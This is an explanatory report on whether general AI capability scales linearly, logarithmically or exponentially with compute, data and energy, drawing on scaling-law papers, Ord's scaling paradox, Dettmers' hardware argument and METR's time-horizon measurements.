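# Whether general AI capability grows linearly or exponentially with compute, data and energy

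## What linear and exponential scaling mean

Scaling an AI system means making it more capable by using more computation, data and electricity. People who agree on the measurements still disagree about how much each additional unit of these inputs helps. Part of the disagreement is over the word "exponential", which people use for three different things: the inputs needed for a gain, the size of the gain, and the growth of spending over the years.

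Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, concedes in his 2025 essay *Three Observations* that the term is a weak one. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who had in mind systems that rival the human brain and are usable almost anywhere a human intelligence would otherwise be needed. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes a system that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Both definitions describe a machine that can do the whole range of thinking work that people do, about as well as a capable person. General capability, whose growth this report examines, is how well a system does across that range.

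### The inputs and how they are tied

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It depends mainly on two quantities: the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, and the tokens it trains on, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives a rule of thumb:

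training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count. According to ZeroEntropy's *Scaling Laws*, an explainer page, Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025.

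Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses when it answers. Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model that writes ten times as much reasoning before it answers uses roughly ten times as much compute on that reasoning.

The rule also links data to compute. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the training compute. A developer who has run out of new text can increase training compute only by enlarging the model or training on the same text again.

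Ten times the compute takes ten times the energy if the chips are the same model and kept equally busy, and less if they are more efficient. To estimate the power draw of a training cluster, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the power of each, then by 1.82 for the surrounding server hardware, then by about 1.08 for cooling and the building's other needs. By this method, ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips at 700 watts each draw nearly 14 megawatts.

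### Five shapes

Let *x* be an input and *y* the output. Four of the shapes differ in how *y* changes when *x* increases tenfold. The formulas below are the simplest of their kind, and extra constants would shift or stretch the curves.

| Shape | Formula | x = 1 | x = 10 | x = 100 | x = 1,000 | Effect of a tenfold rise in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = x | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | multiplies y by 10 |
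| Logarithmic | y = 1 + log₁₀ x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | adds 1 to y |
| Power law (exponent ½) | y = x^½ | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | multiplies y by 3.2 |
| Exponential | y = 2^x | 2 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | raises y to its tenth power |

A power law has the form y = x^k. The relationship is linear when *k* is 1, with diminishing returns when *k* is below 1 and increasing returns when it is above 1. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, uses an exponent of ½ for the effect of compute on the speed of research, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

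People who call AI progress exponential nearly always mean that it is exponential in time. Hardly anyone can mean that capability is exponential in compute, because in the exponential row, going from ten units of compute to a hundred would multiply the output by more than 10²⁶.

Hyperbolic growth is also easiest to define over time. Its formula is y = a / (T − t), where *t* is the date and *T* is the date at which the curve goes to infinity. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The three curves in the next table all start at 1 and reach 2 after five years.

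| Year | Linear, 1 + t/5 | Exponential, 2^(t/5) | Hyperbolic, 10/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | infinite |

For the first five years the curves are so close together that they would be hard to tell apart with noisy data, but then they diverge sharply. No real quantity reaches infinity, so a hyperbola can at best describe growth up to some limit. Hyperbolic growth comes from feedback, in which the level already reached raises the rate of growth. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes feedback of this general kind, with a capability index that stops at 1. More capable models speed up research, and in the full-speed case the first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

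### Loss and the stages of training

Which shape fits AI depends on what *y* measures. A common choice is the loss from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

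*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over a long text, and lower is better.

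Loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable and no model could know for certain how every sentence goes on. ZeroEntropy describes this floor as the entropy left in the text itself. It is the irreducible loss, *E* in the usual formula for loss as a function of compute *C*:

L = E + a / C^k

Only the second term, the reducible part, shrinks as compute grows. If k is 0.05, an illustrative value rather than a fitted one, each tenfold rise in compute multiplies this term by 0.89. It falls from 1 to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71, in steps of 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09. Because the steps are nearly equal, people often call such a curve logarithmic. Strictly, it is a power law, and the difference shows over a long enough range.

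After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a form used for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. It also finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra compute at the time of use. Pretraining loss doesn't capture these improvements, as Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Because pretraining loss reflects only one stage of training,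 its curve may have a different shape from the curve for capability.

### Returns are one thing, the trend over time another

Returns are the change in capability when one input increases and everything else stays fixed, whereas a trend is the change in capability over time, as compute, data, methods and budgets all change at once. Charts of AI progress usually show the trend, but readers can easily draw conclusions about returns from them.

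OpenAI's own loss figures, for example, are plotted against calendar time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The acceleration could have come from a jump in compute, better methods or a different mix of training data. Raschka wrote that he would still love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which one would need to begin studying returns to compute.

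A worked example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose capability is the logarithm of compute, y = log₁₀ C, and compute grows fourfold a year. That is the pace at which *Agreements Have a Clock* has the world's installed computing capacity growing, with a doubling every six months. If compute starts at C₀, then after *t* years it is C₀ × 4^t, and

y = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ 4 ≈ log₁₀ C₀ + 0.6t

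Because capability grows with the logarithm of compute, and compute grows exponentially, capability rises in a straight line, by 0.6 a year. Over five years compute multiplies by 1,024 and capability rises by 3. The capability line alone shows no sign of diminishing returns, even though each year's gain takes four times as much added compute as the last.

If compute doubles every twelve months instead of every six, capability rises by 0.3 a year. After five years, compute has multiplied by 32 and capability has risen by 1.5. A rise of 3 takes ten years instead of five. Progress is half as fast, but it still follows a straight line. The line bends only if compute stops growing exponentially. If the developer instead added the same absolute amount of compute each year, reaching 4, 7 and then 10 times the starting level, capability would rise by 0.60 in the first year, 0.24 in the second and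 0.15 in the third.

If *y* instead follows a power law with exponent ½, the original fourfold growth in compute doubles *y* every year. Progress is then exponential over time, even though this relation also has diminishing returns. If compute only doubles each year, *y* takes two years to double. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a power law to model the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute likewise halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They assume that compute, not researchers' labour, limits the discovery of better methods, which they acknowledge is contestable.

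Better methods let a developer reach the same result with less compute. Effective compute accounts for this, and Whitfill and colleagues write it as A × C, where A is the gain in efficiency and C is training compute. If a new method needs only a third of the operations, A is 3. The gain can come from better training data as well as better model design, and Patel and Han (2026) measure the two separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Suppose that in the straight-line example methods became three times as efficient every year while compute kept quadrupling. Effective compute would grow twelvefold a year, and the line would climb about 1.1 a year instead of 0.6, even though the return on raw compute had not changed.

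### One claim in two forms, and four views

"Logarithmic returns" and "linear gains need exponential resources" describe the same relationship. If y = log₁₀ C, where y is a capability score and C is compute, each tenfold rise in compute adds one point. Solving for compute gives C = 10^y, so each further point takes ten times as much compute as the last. Evidence for one description is therefore evidence for the other, and it is inconsistent to accept the first as good news about AI while rejecting the second as pessimism.

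Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on the value of added intelligence as well as on the equation. In *Three Observations*, Altman writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which means diminishing returns. He still sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon, because he thinks the value of each step in intelligence rises even faster than the cost.

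People who agree on this arithmetic still hold four different views. Some think each further gain in capability takes exponentially more money, chips and power, so progress lasts only as long as the supply of these keeps multiplying. Others accept this but argue that steady gains in intelligence bring exponential gains in what a system can do. A third group expects AI to do AI research, so that each advance would speed up the next and growth would become faster than exponential. A fourth group thinks the question has no answer until capability has a unit, because changing the scale can turn a straight line into an exponential curve, or the reverse.

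## The view that each further gain costs exponentially more

Charts of AI scaling usually have a logarithmic axis for compute, so a straight line can hide how steeply the compute required is rising. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, that this ought to worry the industry more than it does. He gives the GPT series as an example. By his figures, GPT-2 took 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, so each visible improvement needed roughly 70 times the compute of the one before. In every other part of life, he argues, people would expect some improvement after putting in 70 times the resources, and if an approach kept needing such increases, they would conclude that it was failing to scale.

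### A million times the compute to halve the loss

Ord's most striking number comes from results that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), when Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, was working with OpenAI. They trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and found that loss falls as a power law in each input as long as the other inputs aren't holding the model back. For compute their fit is

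L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant. To halve L, a developer has to multiply C by a factor *f* for which f^0.050 = 2. Raising both sides to the power 1/0.050, or 20, gives f = 2²⁰, which is 1,048,576. The exponents for parameters (0.076) and data (0.095) give milder factors of about 9,100 and 1,500. Ord also reads the million straight off the 2020 chart, where loss falls from about 6 to about 3 as compute goes from roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

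Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. He notes that this is polynomial growth, which is slower than exponential growth. Computer scientists often treat problems as tractable if the resources needed to solve them grow polynomially, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3.

Ord is harsher about logarithmic returns, such as those on OpenAI's chart for its reasoning model o1. He says that needing exponentially more compute for linear gains is typical of brute-force search, in which a program tries every possible answer one by one. A thief who tries every code on a lock needs ten times as long for each extra digit. The comparison applies only to the shape of the compute curve, since a model could have the same curve without searching this way. Ord thinks better methods don't change that shape. He cites Epoch AI's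 estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, which lowers the constant multiplying the curve but doesn't change the exponent.

Ord doesn't conclude that the companies were foolish to scale. In 2020 the largest training runs were so small that a big company could afford to make them thousands of times larger, and the result might have been a system able to replace more than half of human labour. He grants that progress over time has been impressive, that the scaling laws have been remarkably smooth, and that profits or real-world effects may grow much faster than the technical measures. AI systems might also become good enough to find better methods themselves. The human mind, which learns without reading the whole internet, shows that far more efficient learners are possible.

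It is also hard to know how much more capable a model becomes when its loss halves. In *The Scaling Series*, a set of essays that extends his argument to reinforcement learning and to the cost of running models, Ord puts the growth in pretraining compute from GPT-1 to GPT-4 at a factor of a million. On the 2020 curve, that increase halves the loss once, but few people who have used both models would say GPT-4 is only twice as good as GPT-1.

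### The part of the loss that compute can remove

If the 2020 formula held at every scale, enough compute would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this was impossible and wrote that the curve must eventually flatten.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the floor. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their aims was to find the best way to divide a budget between a larger model and more text. Kaplan's team had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this they built Chinchilla, which used as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters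 and four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens and *E* the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text.

Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget must trade parameters against tokens. The loss is lowest when *N* grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and *D* as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these into the formula makes both penalties shrink at the same rate, as C^(−k), where

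k = αβ / (α + β)

Halving the reducible part of the loss therefore takes 2^(1/k) times the compute.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| k | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | about 88 times | about 49 times |

With the exponents rounded to 0.34 and 0.28, as in the published paper, the 88 becomes 91. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did the refit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using 240 of the data points, which they recovered from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart. They found that the original fit described those points poorly. It also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann's team had used 20, which was close to the results of their two other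 methods. The original team later confirmed that the fit was wrong because their fitting program had stopped too early. The refit agrees with the 20, so 49 is probably the better estimate.

The floor explains most of the gap between 49 and a million. The refitted formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible, so more compute can reduce only the remaining 0.16. Forty-nine times the compute would halve that remainder to 0.08 and lower the total to 1.90, a fall of 4%. No amount of compute could halve the total, because half of 1.97 is far below the floor of 1.82.

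Fitting a curve without a floor to the same kind of data gives a lower exponent, because part of the loss can't shrink. In the refitted formula, total loss falls with an exponent of about 0.05 near 10²⁰ FLOP, much as Kaplan's team found with their small models. Kaplan's team used different text, so the comparison is rough. At Chinchilla's compute, several thousand times greater, the exponent is only 0.014. Ord noticed that the Chinchilla curve bends on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and took this as a sign that the newer results are even worse than a power law. He is right about total loss, but a floor would produce the same bend. In the fitted formula, the reducible part of the loss still follows a power law, and compute grows as roughly the sixth power of accuracy instead of the 20th.

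Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that each halving of "the amount of this error that's remaining" takes a million times the compute. That holds for total loss on the 2020 curve, but not for the error that compute can still remove. The million-fold figure is therefore good evidence about the range Kaplan's team measured, but it is a poor guide to how much compute the next halving would take.

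The smaller figures are uncertain too, because they depend on the floor, *E*, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from the fit. The two estimates of *E* differ by 0.12, which is most of the 0.16 by which Chinchilla's loss could supposedly still fall. A related problem is that the slope differs from one experimental setting to another, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, classes scaling laws as local empirical models.

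Under the refit, two halvings of the reducible loss still take about 2,400 times the compute, and three take more than 100,000 times. So if each halving counts as an equal step, the compute required still grows exponentially with the number of steps, though the factor per step is much smaller than a million.

### The precedent from older computing

Other programs needed ever larger computers before language models did. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses decades of records from five fields to compare performance with the logarithm of computing power.

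| Field | Measure | Change for each tenfold rise in compute | Variation that compute explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | error in temperature | −0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | match to the real structure, out of 100 | +6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | share of successful wells | +43 percentage points | 85% |

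A chess program has to check exponentially more positions to look further ahead. If each player has ten options at every turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving each box's length, width and height takes eight times the computation. The error in the US weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. The agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

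The last two rows are weaker evidence. The protein figure comes from only five systems. The oil figure covers one company, and the analysts first removed a time trend because the easy wells were already gone.

A larger problem is that programmers were improving their methods throughout, so the table mixes returns to compute with better software. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 processor would have played at Garry Kasparov's level. They argue that compute was still a cause, since engineers in these fields routinely test the effect of adding more. A forecaster can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, estimated when planning its hardware that each tenfold rise in speed would add 200 Elo points. This is close enough to 242 to suggest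 that most of the chess slope comes from compute.

The returns may not be exactly logarithmic. The same paper also fits power laws, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, and these describe the records about as well. For Go, the power law explains 63% of the variation and the logarithmic curve explains 49%, though the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. The shape of the returns also depends on the scale used to measure performance. An Elo rating is already logarithmic in the odds of winning, so the 242 points gained from each tenfold rise in compute multiply a program's odds against the version with a tenth of the compute by about four, which gives it an expected score of about 80%.

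### Dettmers and the end of cheaper chips

Thompson and colleagues warned that if Moore's law failed and computing stopped getting cheaper, exponential increases in compute would bring exponential increases in cost, and progress would slow in many fields. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon and the Allen Institute for AI, makes a similar argument about AI in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He believes in scaling laws and expects more compute to keep improving models, but he thinks further improvements now cost more.

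Suppose each step in capability takes ten times the compute of the last. If chips become ten times cheaper per operation between steps, every step costs the same. If chips stop improving, the second step costs ten times as much as the first, and the fourth costs a thousand times as much. Dettmers thinks chips have almost stopped improving. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but chips must also fetch data from memory, and the cost of doing so falls far more slowly. In his view, the processors used for AI reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added one-off features, such as faster memory and arithmetic on numbers of 16, then 8, then 4 bits, and there is little left to cut from 4. He expected improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027, and said scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

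His title makes a stronger claim than this argument supports. Part of his case is that AGI should include physical work, for which training data are expensive to collect, but that is a separate dispute.

Spending on AI was already growing exponentially well before he says the trouble began. Training compute rose 5,000-fold in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, according to Ord. Cheaper hardware would have supplied a factor of about five at 48% a year, the rate Thompson and colleagues give for Moore's law, and only about 22 with the much faster fall in prices they found for Go programs. Developers got the rest mostly by buying more chips and running them for longer. If chips stopped getting cheaper, developers' bills would rise even faster.

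Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI, published a reply a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers waste most of their existing hardware's capacity. Leading training runs often achieve only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and models in use often achieve less than 10%. Fu also points out that the models of late 2025 had trained on old hardware, so they did not yet reflect what was possible with the newest chips in clusters of more than 100,000. These are good reasons to expect the limit later than Dettmers does. But raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would multiply training compute by five only once. With logarithmic returns, that would give about 0.7 of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and further gains would again require buying more chips.

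In the comments under Dettmers's essay, one reader said that it ignored analog hardware such as memristors, which might be orders of magnitude more efficient. Another pointed to the brain, which the commenter estimated runs on 40 watts. The brain proves that much more efficient machines are physically possible, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to build one within two years.

Fu and Dettmers debated the matter in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* and agreed about the usefulness of present systems. Dettmers is sceptical about the next thousandfold increase in compute but enthusiastic about the results of the last one. He wrote on his blog that month that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, should write more than 90% of code and text.

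### Whether diminishing returns mean a stall

Predicting a stall from logarithmic returns also requires assuming that the inputs will stop growing exponentially before AI reaches the level of capability in question.

Chess shows what can happen without those additions. Chess programs gained an average of about 38 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2019, with strongly diminishing returns throughout, and ended 665 points above the highest human rating ever. Hardware costs peaked with Deep Blue in the 1990s and then fell, while ratings kept rising.

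Ord is surely right that gains from multiplying inputs are limited in time, because the inputs cannot keep multiplying forever. Compute that quadruples every year grows about a million-fold in ten years. At constant prices, a training run that cost $100 million at the start would cost about $100 trillion at the end, which is close to the yearly output of the world economy.

Progress is then more likely to slow than to halt. By Ord's figures, compute grows fourfold a year and better methods multiply its effect by another three. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still triple every year instead of growing twelvefold. On a logarithmic scale, progress would continue at log 3 / log 12, or 44%, of its former speed. This is optimistic if researchers need ever more compute to discover better methods, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume.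 In his comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord expects the push from added compute to "weaken substantially" without disappearing, and thinks this lengthens the time to advanced AI "somewhat".

David Manheim, replying to him there, questioned whether the limit would arrive in time to matter, since it would change little if systems reached the level of a human genius first. How much the limit matters depends on where the thresholds are. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reader's response, gives the example of a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem where a $100 query fails. A small gain on a smooth scale would then be worth a thousandfold increase in cost.

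Developers can also decide that a more expensive step is still worth the money, as Altman expects them to. The engineer Omid Sardari, in *Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress*, compares AI to the oil industry. When the easy wells ran dry, companies kept producing oil through offshore drilling and fracking, at a higher cost per barrel. He interprets diminishing returns as a sign that progress is getting more expensive. The analogy is limited, because oil companies never had to multiply their effort tenfold for each equal increase in output.

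### The forecasts and the models of 2026

Early in 2026 Ord expected "a bit of slowdown this year", though not necessarily much. He thought reinforcement learning had room for about ten times more compute before it matched pretraining, and for another tenfold after that. He had also said that the growth of pretraining had stalled since GPT-4. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a sevenfold acceleration of progress in OpenAI's loss figures. These are one company's results on its own code, but pretraining loss is the measure from which Ord derived his paradox.

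This doesn't affect his claim about returns, since an acceleration that required an enormous jump in compute would still fit the scaling paradox. Because the cause of the acceleration is unknown, the figures also can't confirm Fu's prediction that newer hardware would bring better models.

Dettmers suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau. That forecast failed, since the models of 2026 did not plateau. He also estimated that scaling would continue for one or two more years, a period that doesn't end until December 2027. The progress of models in 2026 doesn't refute what he wrote about chips.

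Nobody has come close to testing the next million-fold increase in compute over GPT-4. That would take 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, 200,000 times the 10²⁶ mark that Grok-3 passed.

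## The view that steady gains in intelligence bring exponential gains in ability

Altman's *Three Observations* (February 2025), the best-known version of this view, makes two separate claims. The first is that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources put in. The second is that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". Altman supports the first with scaling laws, which he says are accurate over many orders of magnitude. He gives no evidence for the second before moving on to its consequence for investment.

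His argument for investment depends on value growing super-exponentially with intelligence. Suppose each tenfold rise in resources adds one point of intelligence, and each point doubles the system's value. Value then grows exponentially with intelligence, but the developer pays ten times as much for twice the value. Value keeps up with spending only if each point multiplies it by at least ten. If value grows super-exponentially, the multiplier rises with each point and may eventually pass ten, but only measurement can show whether it has.

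Altman also observes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Lower prices would increase use even if smarter models were worth no more than before, so growing use doesn't establish the claim about value. He then asks readers to imagine a million software agents, each about as good as an engineer with a few years' experience. Running a million copies takes about a million times the inference compute of running one, so the extra value comes from the number of copies. The length of the tasks that models can complete provides a better argument.

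### Small errors and long tasks

A longer task gives a model more chances to fail. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out what follows from this. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then gets through *t* steps with probability p^t. Setting this equal to 0.5 and solving for *t* gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

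H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 this is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or 69 steps. For p = 0.999 it is 693. Replacing 0.5 with a higher success rate gives the other columns of the table.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
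| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the horizon H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting errors to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer. If that cut raised accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, it would barely show on a test of single steps. For the horizon to double in every period, starting from one step, accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%. Because these gains mostly shrink, progress would appear to be running out on a chart of accuracy.

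This is a good reason to distrust a flattening benchmark, but it doesn't show how much compute the next reduction in errors will take. If the error rate falls as a power law in compute, the horizon rises as a power law with an exponent of the same size, which may be well below 1. Errors that no model could avoid would also limit the horizon. If one step in a thousand depends on information that nobody has supplied, H cannot exceed 693, however large the model is.

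Sinha and colleagues tested the argument with a task that requires neither knowledge nor planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer, with no sign of diminishing gains, although the team did not fit a scaling law because each family had at most four sizes.

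Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant *p*. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, though this drop mostly disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But the more errors the record contained, the more errors the models went on to make, and increasing model size didn't fix this. The team calls this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to be followed by more mistakes.

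Models that reason in writing before they answer didn't have this problem. At turn 100, the accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions didn't fall even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The team then measured how many numbers a model could add in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could add no more than six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,800 steps and Gemini one in about 540. On a one-step test they would score 99.99% and 99.8%, a difference few people would consider important.

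Real work differs from this task in ways that affect the result in both directions. An agent may have many possible actions at each step, and some are harder than others. It may also notice and undo a mistake, so that one error doesn't ruin the task. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### How METR measures the time horizon

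METR measures task length in human working time instead of steps. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other colleagues at METR, introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its results, contractors with about five years' experience on average first attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

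probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the probability of success is one half. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

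METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 completed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If agents failed only through random slips at a constant rate, they would complete each task near their horizon about half the time. Success therefore depends a lot on what a task demands, and the step formula can explain only part of METR's trend.

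In March 2025 the horizon of the best models was around 50 minutes, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data up to then much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the measurement with 228 tasks instead of 170 and found faster growth in recent years. The first three rows of the table come from that January update. The last row comes from METR's November update, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand from The Information.

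| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Recent models, as of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Part of the change came from switching to a new set of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

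By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was much too low. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

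Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks. Faisal puts the resulting figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week. The update also included work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

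### How far the curve depends on the tasks

METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly along a logarithmic scale of length, so a sceptic can argue that the exponential trend comes partly from the scale. If models' scores rise by the same amount each year, and each equal step in score corresponds to tasks twice as long, the time horizon will double at regular intervals.

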